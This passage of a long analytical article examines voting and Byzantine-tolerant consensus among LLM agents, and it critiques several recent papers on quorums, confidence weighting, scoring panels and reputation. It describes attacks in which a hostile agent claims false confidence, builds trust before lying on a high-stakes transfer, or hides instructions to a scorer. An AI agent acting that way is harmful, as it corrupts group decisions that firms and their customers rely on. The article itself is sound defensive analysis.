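where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. For models with an error rate of 5%, a correlation of 0.75 gives a floor of 2.9%, while a correlation of 0.45 gives 0.7%. Drawing agents from different families could thus reduce the floor to about a quarter, if the correlations from the medical questions carried over to the firm's work.

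The measured gain was much smaller. The best group of five models had an error rate of 16.3%, against 17.0% for the five most accurate models. In one run, the best single model was wrong 16.9% of the time. The researchers had even used labelled data to fit the rule for combining answers, a step that a simple majority vote doesn't involve. A selection method that penalised similarity did worse. It brought in models with an accuracy of only 66% or 67%, and its error rate levelled off at around 17.3%.

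*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even less favourable result for voting. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting gave no way to identify which one. On questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. These shared errors may not explain the whole shortfall, since a vote also lets weaker models overrule the best one.

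Models that judge other texts also seem to have this problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine judge models is worth two effective votes. The study used sets of language-inference questions that include many ambiguous cases. By the formula above, an average correlation of about 0.4 would reduce nine votes to two.

Some evidence also favours voting. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared several methods for picking the best of 12 candidate solutions that one strong model wrote for each problem. Agreement among different models was the strongest method on every benchmark that still left room for improvement, and on a set of competition mathematics problems it matched a perfect selector. On questions of truthfulness, however, *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) found that polling gave no consistent improvement over a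 single answer across five benchmarks, even at 25 times the cost.

The type of question probably explains much of the difference. Models can get a calculation wrong in many ways, so the wrong answers scatter and the right one collects the most votes. A common misconception leads many models to the same false answer. *LLMs as a Jury* attributes its success to errors that differ between models, and its formula includes a floor for the errors they share. Judging whether a refund claim is genuine looks more like a question of truthfulness, while checking the sum on an invoice looks more like a calculation.

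Letting the agents talk before they vote doesn't remove shared errors. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) studied groups of small open models that discussed factual claims, and some groups confidently agreed that false claims were true. The models had at most nine billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the much larger models that firms usually deploy. The study still suggests an easy precaution, which is to have pairs of copies of a model discuss claims known to be false and check whether they move towards accepting them.

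### The honest quorum problem

He and Yu use the term "honest quorum problem" for cases where enough honest agents to form a quorum approve the same invalid action. "Honest" here means only that an agent follows the protocol by identifying itself, responding on time and never equivocating. In their example, which resembles the payments firm's access request, several agents review a proposal to give a service account write access to a production system. They all receive the same evidence and sign valid votes, and a quorum approves the change even though it breaches the boundary meant to isolate the system's controls.

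Agreement does not imply validity, and one counterexample is enough to prove it. Suppose no agents are Byzantine and the request is invalid, but enough agents to form a quorum each sign a single approval for the same request and the same evidence. The signatures are valid and no agent has equivocated, so a consensus protocol that accepts properly formed votes will adopt the decision everywhere. The protocol has met its guarantees of agreement and termination, but the decision is wrong. This example doesn't establish how often such cases occur.

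A more elaborate voting rule cannot solve the problem if it depends only on who voted and how. Agents that share a mistake could cast the same votes for an invalid request as for a valid one, and a rule that accepts those votes in one case must accept them in the other. This is also true of weighted votes or a higher quorum, because some combination of votes is still enough for approval.

He and Yu also prove a general form of the lower bound from the opening example. Let C be an event in which a group of similar agents, large enough to form a quorum, all approve the same invalid request. The probability of approving an invalid request is at least the probability of C. Adding more agents of the same kind does not change the probability of C.

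Guaranteeing validity therefore takes more than agreement. He and Yu list a deterministic test of validity, a trusted verifier, independent evidence, and a proven limit on how many honest agents will approve a bad request. The first three are external checks. If a rule engine caught nine in ten of the shared mistakes in the opening example, it would lower the floor from 1% to 0.1%, which adding more agents could not do.

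The check must not be vulnerable to whatever misled the agents. He and Yu point out that a poisoned source or an outdated snapshot can mislead agents that would otherwise reason differently. A rule engine that reads the account's rights from the same outdated snapshot would repeat the agents' mistake. For the access request, the firm could have the engine fetch the rights directly from the system that enforces them.

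### Quorums that allow for honest mistakes

If no external check exists, the firm has to rely on a limit on honest mistakes. He and Yu use two error budgets. The budget e is the largest number of honest agents expected to approve a bad request. The budget u is the largest number of honest agents whose support would be missing for a good request, because they reject it, abstain, run out of time or reply in a form that the system cannot match with the others. With N agents, of which at most f are Byzantine, the quorum q must meet three conditions:

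- **No bad approval:** q > f + e. Hostile and mistaken agents together cannot reach the quorum.
- **No conflicting decisions:** 2q > N + f. Any two quorums share at least one agent that does not equivocate.
- **Good requests can pass:** q ≤ N − f − u. Enough honest agents remain even if all the hostile ones withhold their votes.

The condition against conflicting decisions does not include e, because a mistaken honest agent still signs only one vote. Tolerating honest mistakes therefore takes fewer agents than tolerating lies. With one Byzantine agent and two mistaken ones, the 3f + 1 bound would require ten agents if all three were counted as Byzantine, but seven can be enough under He and Yu's conditions, as the table shows.

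| Byzantine agents (f) | False approvals (e) | Missing support (u) | Quorums that work when N = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | None |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | None |
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 or 5 |

The group with two Byzantine agents and no honest mistakes is the classical case, and it leaves no room for an additional failure. If even one honest agent may also approve a bad request or fail to approve a good one, avoiding conflicting decisions requires a quorum of at least five, but a good request is certain to get only four votes.

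The rows with one Byzantine agent follow an illustration by He and Yu. They imagine one group of seven agents from three model families and another of seven copies of one model. The varied group can work with a quorum of five. The copies could produce five false approvals, so their quorum would have to be seven, but only four of them would be certain to approve a good request. He and Yu invented these budgets to demonstrate the calculation, so the figures are not evidence that variety reduces e by that much.

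A trusted collector announces only one result, so the firm can drop the condition against conflicting decisions for refunds and access requests. The transfer between companies still has to meet all three conditions.

Each budget comes with a probability that the true number will exceed it. In the opening example, suppose one of seven agents is Byzantine and the other six are honest. If the firm accepts a 5% chance of exceeding the budget, it can set e at one. If it accepts only a 2% chance, e rises to two. To keep the chance below 1%, the firm must also allow for the common cause, which raises e to six. The quorum would then have to be larger than seven, which is impossible with only seven agents.

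The firm also has to estimate these numbers. He and Yu propose running the agents on tasks with known answers, counting the false approvals for each bad request, and using a cautious upper estimate. Even if the false approvals stay within the budget on all 500 bad requests in a test, the firm can be 95% confident only that they exceed it less than 0.6% of the time. He and Yu warn that a few hundred examples cannot support a claim that the failure rate is one in a million. They recommend repeating the test at least every 30 days, and whenever a model, document source or tool changes.

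Some of the missing support reflects differences in formatting rather than judgment. He and Yu describe two models that write the same storage permission with its parts in a different order. A program that compares the raw text would treat these as separate proposals and split the votes. Converting each proposal to a standard form reduces u with little effort, as long as it doesn't merge permissions that differ in effect.

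The calculation is less reliable for new tasks because its estimates apply only to the kind of task that the firm tested. On an unfamiliar task, the jury theorem can even work in reverse, so that adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If each agent is wrong 60% of the time and votes independently, the majority is wrong 68% of the time in a group of five and 71% in a group of seven. The firm cannot tell whether its agents would be right more than half the time on the access request. He and Yu's procedure would abstain or pass such a request to a person instead of putting it to a vote.

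Attackers can also seek out the tasks on which agents fail. An average error rate applies only if requests arrive in their usual mix. A fraudster who finds wording that fools the firm's model can submit it repeatedly, so a shared flaw that affects 1% of ordinary requests would affect every one of the fraudster's. Even when refunds are a familiar kind of task, a particular claim may be designed to exploit a weakness that the test never covered.

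### When a wrong answer is treated as a crash

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Lyzr, which builds agents for businesses, makes a much more optimistic case for voting. Lyzr's system divides a job into small steps, has several inexpensive models perform each one, groups similar answers and chooses from the largest group. It starts with five answers and can request more, up to thirteen, if the vote is close. The paper reports 3.4 errors per million steps, the Six Sigma standard in manufacturing, from models that each err 5% of the time.

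Patel and colleagues treat a model's error as a crash fault because the error is not a deliberate attempt to defeat the vote. They conclude that 2f + 1 agents can tolerate f errors, which is fewer agents than Byzantine faults require. The number is right for a majority vote with a trusted collector, but the comparison with crashes is misleading. If agents fail only by crashing, every answer that arrives is good, whereas a mistaken agent adds a vote for a wrong answer.

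Having more than f faults is more dangerous in a voting system than in a crash-tolerant one. Too many crashes stop a crash-tolerant system, and somebody notices, whereas too many matching errors make a voting system return the wrong answer with no sign of failure. This can happen even when no agent is hostile.

The figure of 3.4 per million therefore depends on how often errors coincide. Patel and colleagues assume that errors are independent and that mistaken agents rarely settle on the same wrong answer. According to their appendix, the defect rates come from the binomial formula, so they are calculated from an assumed error rate, not counted from observed failures. For a majority of thirteen, the formula gives about 1.0 error per million, not 3.4. Confirming a rate of 3.4 per million by observation, with 95% confidence, would take around 880,000 steps without an error.

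The procedure also differs from the formula. Thirteen agents vote only if the first five don't settle the result, and by default three matching answers out of five are enough to settle it. Three agents that make the same mistake can therefore decide the result before the system consults more than five. However, the paper's case studies describe 3–2 votes after which the system collected more answers, which is inconsistent with that default.

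Patel and colleagues do consider correlation. In their model, all the agents share one outcome with probability ρ and err independently otherwise, which gives an error rate of

(1 − ρ) × (error rate of an independent vote) + ρ × (error rate of one agent).

The reported correlation is about 0.08 when the agents use models from different families. At a 5% error rate, the shared part alone is 0.08 × 5% = 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million, more than a thousand times the target. Using thirteen agents instead of five would lower the total error rate only from about 0.5% to 0.4%.

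The paper nevertheless concludes that the system could tolerate a correlation of 0.99. This is an algebraic mistake, because its formula for the highest tolerable correlation gives one minus the correct value. For thirteen agents, the correct limit is about 0.00005. None of the language model measurements described above suggests that a firm could get the correlation anywhere near that low.

The system may still be worth using. By the same correlated formula, it would reduce a 5% error rate to 0.4% if the reported correlation holds for the firm's own tasks. In one case study, one agent added up an invoice column incorrectly while the other four got it right. Voting handles this kind of slip well, and dividing work into small steps with definite answers makes such slips easier to isolate.

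A close vote can also be a warning. When five agents split 3–2 over the severity of a security flaw, the system collected four more answers, and the disagreement prompted a human review. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting cannot correct a bias all the agents share, and they saw voting fail on ambiguous tasks and on tasks that needed knowledge none of the agents had. When the agents share a mistake, there may be no split to prompt a review. A firm that sends only contested decisions to a person should therefore also send some unanimous ones.

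## Experiments with hostile or faulty agents in the group

A group that can reach the right result despite its honest agents' mistakes may still reach the wrong one when a few hostile agents also vote. Suppose seven agents vote to approve or reject a request, and a trusted collector counts the votes. The hostile agents always vote for the wrong result, and the honest ones make mistakes independently. The binomial formula then gives the probability of a wrong majority.

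| Hostile agents among seven | Adversary fraction | Wrong majority if honest agents err 5% of the time | Wrong majority if honest agents err 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.02% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 14% | 0.2% | 9.9% |
| 2 | 29% | 2.3% | 26% |
| 3 | 43% | 19% | 59% |
| 4 | 57% | 100% | 100% |

With a 5% error rate, the vote is still more reliable than one honest agent when two of the seven are hostile, but not when three are. With a 20% error rate, it is more reliable only if no more than one is hostile. A majority vote can therefore become less reliable than a single honest agent well before half the agents are hostile. When few agents are hostile, mistakes that the honest agents share would reduce the vote's reliability further.

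Researchers have mostly tested more complex arrangements than this. The agents in them bargain, report their confidence or score one another's answers. Some of these arrangements fail with a single hostile agent.

### Agents that negotiate an agreement

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had groups of language models play a game in which each agent starts with a random whole number between 0 and 50 and the group has to settle on one number. No agent has any reason to prefer one number to another. In each round, every agent sends the others a number and a short justification, then votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two-thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The result counts as valid consensus if all the honest agents hold the same number and one of them started with it.

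The groups often failed even when every agent was honest. Only 41.6% of 600 such runs ended in valid consensus. The rate was 46.6% for groups of four and 33.3% for groups of sixteen. Model size made a larger difference, with Qwen3-14B succeeding in 67.4% of runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%.

Warning agents that Byzantine agents might be present also made consensus less likely, even when there were none. Qwen3-14B reached valid consensus in 59.1% of runs with the warning in its prompt. Without it, the model succeeded in 75.4% of runs and needed about half as many rounds. A firm that tells its agents to distrust one another may therefore find that they reach agreement less often.

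The models had to improvise the agreement themselves. In a group of honest agents that all receive the same messages, ordinary code could reach valid consensus after one exchange by picking the smallest opening number. The experiment doesn't test protocol code wrapped around model outputs, so the 41.6% figure doesn't estimate how often such a system would fail.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four hostile agents to eight honest ones running on Qwen3-14B, so that hostile agents made up between one-ninth and one-third of the group. They ran each setting 25 times. They report that even one hostile agent made the success rate collapse, mostly because the group ran out of time. The honest agents rarely stopped on an invalid result. The hostile agents could not send conflicting messages to different agents, impersonate others or suppress messages, so they could disrupt the group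 only through argument and obstruction.

The rules of the game help explain why the damage took this form. Hostile agents had instructions to prevent agreement, and a timeout counted as a win for them. An attacker who wanted a particular number, as a fraudster wants a particular payment, would behave differently. The stopping rule also made obstruction easy. With one hostile agent and eight honest ones, six votes end the game, so it can end even if two honest agents don't vote to stop. With three or four hostile agents, ending the game takes eight votes, so if the hostile agents refuse, all eight honest agents must vote to stop in the same round.

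One line in the honest agents' instructions may have added to the stalling. It said that all agents had to propose the same value to win, which a single hostile agent can prevent, so an honest agent that took the line literally would never vote to stop. Elsewhere, the instructions required only the honest agents to match.

One hostile agent in nine is therefore enough to make free negotiation dangerous, and a smaller share may be too, at least for this model and this game. The result provides little evidence about majority voting, in which a hostile agent can't prolong the discussion.

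A single hostile agent can also spoil the result when a model combines the group's answers instead of counting them. In a mixture of agents, several models answer a question, and other models read those answers and write a new one. According to Berdoz and colleagues, *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) found that one deceptive agent is enough to cancel the gains from such a mixture. Their account is second-hand and gives no figures, but the weakness is plausible because the model that writes the combined answer doesn't need a quorum, so one persuasive answer may outweigh several correct ones.

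### Confidence as a voting weight

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) claims a much higher tolerance, with a group of seven agents able to stay correct when six are Byzantine. In its protocol, CP-WBFT, each agent first adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The group then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence and uses the number of supporters only to break ties, so one very confident agent can overrule six others.

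The protocol measures confidence in two ways. One is to ask the model to state a number between 0 and 1 alongside its answer. The other is to read the model's hidden states, the internal values it computes while producing the answer. Zheng and colleagues average these values over the words of the answer, compress them to 256 numbers and feed them to a small classifier trained to predict whether the answer is right.

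The six "Byzantine" agents were weaker models that tried to answer correctly. In the tests of stated confidence, the Byzantine agents used GPT-3.5 Turbo and the honest agent used GPT-4o-mini. In the hidden-state tests, the Byzantine agents used Llama 3 8B and the honest agent used Llama 3.1 8B. The Byzantine agents had no instructions to lie, collude or exaggerate their confidence.

The stand-ins for hostile agents were often right. On school maths problems, the fully connected group of seven averaged 70% accuracy before the agents communicated. Even if the one honest agent was always right, the six stand-ins must have averaged 65%, whereas truly hostile agents would have scored close to zero.

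Zheng and colleagues picked the ten questions in each test because the stronger model did well on them and the weaker one badly, as the caption to one set confirms. In the hidden-state tests, initial accuracy was exactly one in seven, as it would be if the honest agent were right on every question and the others always wrong. The classifier then only had to identify which model was right, and the group scored ten out of ten on every network. Even if the ten questions had been chosen at random, a perfect score would be compatible with a true failure rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

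On larger test sets, the classifier judged about 85% of the maths answers correctly, so it would sometimes classify a wrong answer as correct. Another run, with fourteen stand-ins and one honest agent, again scored 100%. This adds little evidence, because the number of weak agents hardly matters when the most confident answer wins.

Stated confidence worked less well. On ten questions about whether a request was safe to answer, such as how to kill someone in a video game, the fully connected group got three right. In a pilot with the same questions and models but no confidence scores, the group got eight right. Weighting by stated confidence can make a decision worse even when no agent deliberately misreports its confidence.

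These results do not refute the one-third bound. The bound concerns participants that may send any message, while the stand-ins followed the protocol and reported their confidence honestly. The bound also concerns agreement among honest participants, and when six of seven agents are Byzantine, only one honest participant remains, so there is no agreement to reach. The perfect scores instead measured whether the final selected answer was correct. When the agents formed a chain, only three of the seven held the right answer at the end, yet the group scored 100%. Selecting the final answer required one place where all the confidence scores were visible, which amounts to a trusted collector.

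The bound still allows a group to find one right answer among seven if it has a good test of correctness. The hidden-state classifier is an imperfect test of this kind. A firm can use it only with models it runs itself, because commercial model services generally do not expose hidden states. For the transfer between two companies, the firm would have to rely on the other company's machine to report its hidden states accurately, and a hostile machine could invent them.

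In their pilot, Zheng and colleagues also tried "traditional" agents with fixed answers. These groups of seven tolerated at most two or three malicious members, depending on the network. A simple majority vote among seven also tolerates at most three.

### What happens when one agent lies about its confidence

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested the attack that the earlier experiment left out. Their usual group has four strong honest agents, two weak honest agents and one hostile agent, which gives a wrong answer and claims a confidence of 1.0. Under CP-WBFT, that claim could spread through the whole group. On 30 commonsense questions, average accuracy in a fully connected group fell from 69.0% before the exchange to 14.3% afterwards.

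In the retest, self-reported confidence failed once one agent in seven was hostile. The attack targeted only the confidence that agents state, and the hidden-state classifier remains untested against deliberate manipulation. The practical lesson for a firm is that no agent should be able to set the weight of its own vote.

Lee and colleagues propose a replacement called Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), in which each agent scores the answers it receives. SAC adapts Weighted Mean-Subsequence-Reduced (W-MSR), an older algorithm for networks of sensors and robots. In W-MSR, each participant holds a number and receives its neighbours' numbers. It ignores up to F of the highest values above its own and up to F of the lowest below it, then averages the rest with its own. Suppose an agent's risk score is 40, its neighbours report 35, 45, 50 and 100, F is 1, and the weights are equal. The agent drops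 35 and 100, then averages 40, 45 and 50 to get 45.

Answers in words have no highest or lowest value, so SAC ranks them by quality:

1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer between 0 and 1.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours and scores the answers they send back.
3. It discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own.
4. It reads the remaining answers with their scores and either revises its own answer or keeps it.

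The agents repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, six in these experiments. The network must also have enough connections that discarding F answers never cuts part of it off. Lee and colleagues call a network r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents within it, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. They require r to be at least F + 1. A fully connected group of seven is 4-robust, so it meets the condition for F = 3.

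The filter guarantees only that every answer a reliable agent keeps scores at least as well as the lowest-scoring answer from any reliable agent. If an agent's model mistakenly gives a false answer a score of 0.9, the agent may adopt that answer even though the guarantee holds. The filter also does not ensure that reliable agents finish with the same answer, so it cannot replace Byzantine-tolerant consensus between the two companies.

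The table gives results for fully connected groups. Each group's figure is how often a majority vote of all seven agents, taken after the exchange, was correct. The figure for a strong agent is its average accuracy before the exchange in the SAC runs.

| Test | Strong honest model | Hostile agents | One strong agent | Group with CP-WBFT | Group with SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 maths problems | GPT-4o-mini | 1 of 7 | 81% | 43% | 80% |
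| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5 | 1 of 7 | 83% | 17% | 83% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 1 of 7 | 68% | 47% | 74% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1 of 7 | 74% | 0% | 77% |
| HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 of 7 | 100% | 10% | 93% |

SAC is clearly the better of the two protocols, but its groups perform about as well as one strong agent. That is still useful to a firm that cannot tell which of its agents are strong and which are hostile. However, seven agents running six rounds make 7 × (1 + 2 × 6) = 91 model calls, and each agent must make its thirteen calls one after another.

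Lee and colleagues compared SAC only with CP-WBFT, not with a majority vote taken before any discussion. The published figures for the HMMT-25 competition problems imply that such a vote would have been right every time, by four votes to three. The four honest agents began with 100% accuracy, and average accuracy across all seven agents was 57.1%, or four-sevenths, so the three hostile agents were always wrong. SAC used 91 calls and got about one problem in fifteen wrong.

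That comparison favours voting because the honest agents made no mistakes. If each had erred independently on 5% of the problems, the vote would have failed on 19% of them, as in the opening table. Discussion might then have helped by correcting some of the honest agents before they voted. The experiment cannot show how high the error rate must be for discussion to justify the extra calls.

The attack was also mild for a protocol that ignores reported confidence. The hostile agents replayed stored answers from a weaker model, so SAC had to handle wrong answers but no attempts to deceive the agents scoring them. Accuracy did not fall steadily when Lee and colleagues replaced weak honest agents with hostile ones, because replacing a weak model with stored answers from a weak model changes little. In a fully connected group of seven on 30 maths problems, SAC scored 83% with one hostile agent,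 87% with two and 93% with three. A more demanding test would use an attacker who writes a convincing false proof or hides instructions to the scorer inside an answer.

### Scoring panels and the geometric median

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* describes DecentLLMs, a system in which worker agents answer independently and a separate panel of evaluator agents scores every answer. Each evaluator awards up to 20 points on each of five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logical consistency. The protocol combines the panel's scores for each answer and selects the answer with the highest total.

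Hostile evaluators can give full marks to a bad answer and zero to the good ones. The protocol limits their influence by taking the geometric median of the evaluators' scores. It treats each evaluator's five scores as a point in five-dimensional space and finds the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A few extreme points shift this median much less than they would an average. Jo and Park rely on earlier work for the claim that the median tolerates slightly under half of the evaluators being hostile, and do not prove it for their protocol. They also assume a known limit on message delays and use signed messages, and the one-third bound does not apply under those conditions.

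Jo and Park report 71% accuracy in their main comparison, on 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The two alternatives, in which a leader proposes an answer and the others vote on it, reach 64% with a two-thirds quorum and 50% with a simple majority. Jo and Park did not run either of these alternatives, but assumed that the leader's proposal would have a fixed rank among the workers' answers. With nine workers, their formulas rank it fourth for the two-thirds quorum and fifth for the majority.

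These ranks make the alternatives look weak. They assume that agents with worse answers would vote for the leader's, so the fifth-best of nine answers would win a narrow majority. But a leader could equally propose the best answer. The baselines therefore represent roughly the worst proposal that would still pass, and the 21-point advantage over majority voting is not a measured difference between two working systems. It also does not apply to a direct vote in which the most common answer wins.

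The evaluators also had an advantage because the workers ran on small open models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, while the panel included Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. Jo and Park do not report how often one of these stronger models would have answered correctly by itself. A firm that can afford such a panel should first try using one of the stronger models alone.

Jo and Park publish every evaluator's scores for one question, so readers can check what the geometric median contributed. Eight honest evaluators scored ten answers, including one from a hostile worker that inserted advertisements and altered numbers. Jo and Park then added hostile evaluators one at a time. The protocol chose a correct answer with up to six hostile evaluators, but it chose the hostile worker's answer when there were seven out of fifteen.

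In this example, a plain average would have tolerated only one fewer hostile evaluator than the geometric median did. The honest evaluators gave the best answer 710 points in total and the hostile worker's answer 181. Each hostile evaluator adds 100 points to the bad answer and none to the good one, so the bad answer has the higher average only when there are at least six hostile evaluators.

The ordinary median of the evaluators' total scores, an even simpler rule, would have withstood more hostile evaluators. With seven of them, that median is 39 for the hostile answer and 66 for each of two correct answers. The geometric median probably failed because the seven identical hostile points all pull in the same direction, while the eight honest points differ and partly cancel one another. One example cannot establish that the ordinary median is generally better, but it shows why an honest majority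 is not enough unless the honest scores are also reasonably close together.

The honest evaluators' totals were not always close, ranging from 66 to 100 for the winning answer. One wrong answer received a combined score of 83.0, while a correct one received 55.6. A robust method of combining scores cannot correct poor judgments by honest evaluators, just as voting cannot correct mistakes that voters share.

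DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds to reach consensus, regardless of the number of Byzantine agents. Jo and Park say they timed the phase in which evaluators exchange their results. Sending short lists of scores should not take nearly four minutes, so the figure probably includes model calls. The leader-based alternatives slowed almost in proportion to the number of Byzantine agents, but Jo and Park simulated them and assumed the worst case, in which Byzantine leaders come one after another.

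A 221-second delay might be acceptable for the access request, but for a 20-dollar refund it would keep the customer waiting for a decision that one agent can make in seconds.

### Votes weighted by reputation

A firm could instead give more weight to the votes of agents that have performed well. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) propose such a protocol, WBFT, in *Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models Network*. A leader sends its answer to the other agents, and each votes for that answer unless it considers its own better. The leader's answer passes when the votes for it carry more than two-thirds of the total weight. An agent's weight combines the quality of its past answers with a trust score.

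The proof of correctness still assumes 3f + 1 participants. In effect, the one-third limit now applies to the hostile agents' share of the weight instead of their number. Suppose three of seven agents are hostile and have a weight of 0.10 each, while the four honest agents have 0.175 each. The honest agents hold 0.70 of the weight, just above two-thirds, and can decide without the others. With equal weights, they would hold only 0.57 and could not. Reputation can therefore raise the tolerated fraction of hostile agents, but only if those agents already have lower weights.

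No hostile model in the evaluation tried to earn trust and then abuse it. Fifteen volunteers provided the quality scores by rating answers from ten models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Luo and colleagues drew the trust scores from assumed statistical distributions and calculated security and latency in simulations.

Their measure of "consensus security" is the probability that a leader's proposal collects more than two-thirds of the weight. This is closer to liveness than to safety, because a harmful proposal that passes would count as a success. When each agent approves with 90% probability, the rival protocols already succeed in over 98% of cases, and WBFT adds about 1.2%.

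Luo and colleagues also conclude that security improves when trust is spread less evenly among the agents. Their formula implies the opposite when each agent approves with a probability above two-thirds, because more uneven weights make the result depend on fewer voters and lower the chance of reaching the threshold. An agent with more than a third of the weight can block any decision by itself, so a firm that weights votes by reputation should cap each agent's weight below a third.

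The simulated latency was 27% to 83% lower than that of three other protocols, including PBFT. These figures cover messages over a slow wireless link and leave out the time models need to write and compare answers. For agents in a data centre, where model calls usually take far longer than messages, the reduction in latency could be negligible.

The volunteers also scored WBFT's answers 20.5% higher than those of a single model and 8.8% higher than those of a group without the consensus protocol. In another test, four models wrote instructions for avoiding a collision in 20 accident scenarios. The instructions that WBFT chose averaged 92.25 out of 100, while each model's own averaged between 86 and 88. These scores are opinions about written text, and the description of the driving test mentions no hostile agent.

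In WBFT, the leader of a round sets the other agents' weights, and the simulations don't test a leader that favours its accomplices. Even if the leader is honest, an agent's reputation from past decisions may not predict how it will act on a rare, high-stakes one. An attacker who controlled one of the payments firm's agents could have it judge thousands of 20-dollar refunds correctly to build up its weight, then lie for the first time about the large transfer.

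## Experiments that compare protocols across kinds of task

When no agent is hostile, the best protocol may depend mainly on the task. Several agents may help with a question that has separate parts but interfere with each other on one that doesn't. If the kind of task reliably predicted the best protocol, a firm could classify each request on arrival and choose a protocol accordingly.

*MDAgents* (2024) describes an early system built on this idea. The system checks how complex a medical question is, then recruits either a single clinician agent or a team. A business would need to know whether complexity, or anything else it can observe in advance, predicts which protocol will do best.

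### A routing table for business tasks

Tuan compared four protocols on the same 30 business tasks, one for each combination of six industries and five problem classes. The protocols were a single agent, debate with an arbiter, consensus and synthesis. Tuan's consensus is close to a majority vote, because agents make independent proposals and the shared or majority recommendation wins. Synthesis merges several proposals into one answer.

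Tuan ran every combination three times on each of four models, which produced 1,440 outputs. The original plan included three of the models, and Tuan later added the fourth, from OpenAI, as a check. Claude Sonnet scored each output from 0 to 1 against a fixed rubric.

Before the experiment, Tuan registered a prediction of the best protocol for each class.

| Class of task | Predicted best | Actual best (Gemma; Qwen; Sonnet; OpenAI) | Largest gap between the two |
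|---|---|---|---|
| High-uncertainty risk decision | Consensus | Single agent; consensus; single agent; debate | 0.034 |
| Conflicting objectives | Debate | Single agent; consensus; consensus; consensus | 0.060 |
| Novel design | Synthesis | Consensus; synthesis; synthesis; consensus | 0.006 |
| Structured compliance check | Consensus | Single agent on all four | 0.096 |
| Ambiguous requirements | Synthesis | Consensus; consensus; consensus; single agent | 0.015 |

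The predicted protocol came first in three of the 20 combinations of task class and model, fewer than the five expected from random guessing. One other combination, novel design on Gemma, was a tie to four decimal places.

Tuan then applied a looser standard, under which a prediction counts as a hit if the predicted protocol scores within 0.10 of the best one. All 20 predictions passed, but this standard was not part of the registered plan, and it is too loose to test the predictions in some classes of task. For conflicting objectives, the best and worst protocols were only 0.02 to 0.06 apart, depending on the model, so any choice would have passed. Debate, the predicted winner, came last on all four models and still counted as four hits. With a margin of 0.05, five of the 20 predictions would have missed.

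A routing table is useful only if it does better than using one protocol for everything. Tuan publishes the average score of every protocol for two of the five classes (conflicting objectives and compliance checks). In both, a single agent scored higher than the protocol the table assigns, on all four models.

### Why extra agents did harm on compliance checks

On compliance checks, a single agent beat consensus by 0.038 to 0.096, depending on the model. The difference is statistically clear only for Gemma and Qwen, and this class of task has just six tasks.

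One of those tasks concerned a 450 million dong cash deposit at a Vietnamese bank, where deposits above 400 million trigger a report. The low-scoring groups usually noticed that the deposit was over the threshold and listed the main duties. But they also added foreign sanctions lists and claims about penalties, which were errors under the rubric. The worst group answer scored 0.20, while a single agent scored 1.00.

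Groups produced 216 outputs in this class, and 62 of them scored at least 0.05 below the matching single-agent output. The judge objected to incorrect citations in all 62, and to a wrong or missing obligation in 32. Combining several answers seems to collect each agent's unnecessary claims along with its correct ones. But Tuan examined only the low-scoring outputs, so the counts don't show how many group answers contained incorrect citations and still scored well.

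Tuan also had a second judge, GPT-5.1, rescore the 480 outputs from the first run. The two judges' scores had a correlation of only 0.40. Tuan attributes this to GPT-5.1 being more lenient, but adding the same amount to every score would not change the correlation, so the judges must also have disagreed about which answers were better.

GPT-5.1 still scored the single agent higher on compliance checks for the three planned models. For the OpenAI model, it gave consensus a perfect average of 1.00 and the single agent 0.945. Tuan suspects that GPT-5.1 favours output from its own model family, but that alone wouldn't explain the reversal, because the OpenAI model wrote both sets of answers. With six outputs per protocol, the reversal may be due to chance.

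Under the second judge, GPT-5.1, 13 of the 15 planned predictions fell within the 0.10 band. Both misses were compliance checks, where consensus scored 0.16 below the single agent on Qwen and 0.25 below it on Sonnet. Tuan nevertheless writes in the conclusion that every prediction stayed within the band under this judge too.

After seeing the results, Tuan revised the routing table. Compliance checks now go to a single agent unless the rules conflict or confidence is low. Conflicting objectives go to debate if the firm must choose between incompatible options, and to consensus or synthesis if it has to balance several goals. The other three classes keep their original protocols. The recommendation of debate has little support, since Tuan tested conflicting objectives only as a single class, and debate came last in it.

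Each task in the experiment came with its class already assigned, but somebody also has to decide which class a real request belongs to. The payments firm's access request could count as a high-uncertainty risk decision, a compliance check or a case of ambiguous requirements, and the revised table lists a different protocol for each. The quality scores don't translate directly into risk either, because a score 0.06 lower could mean a missing detail in a report or a wrong approval.

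### Voting, consensus and judges on benchmark questions

Tests with known answers avoid the problem of disagreeing judges. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) had groups of three agents answer questions from six benchmarks and changed only the decision protocol. All three agents ran on the same Llama 3 model but had different expert personas. Consensus here means talking until enough agents agree, unlike in Tuan's study.

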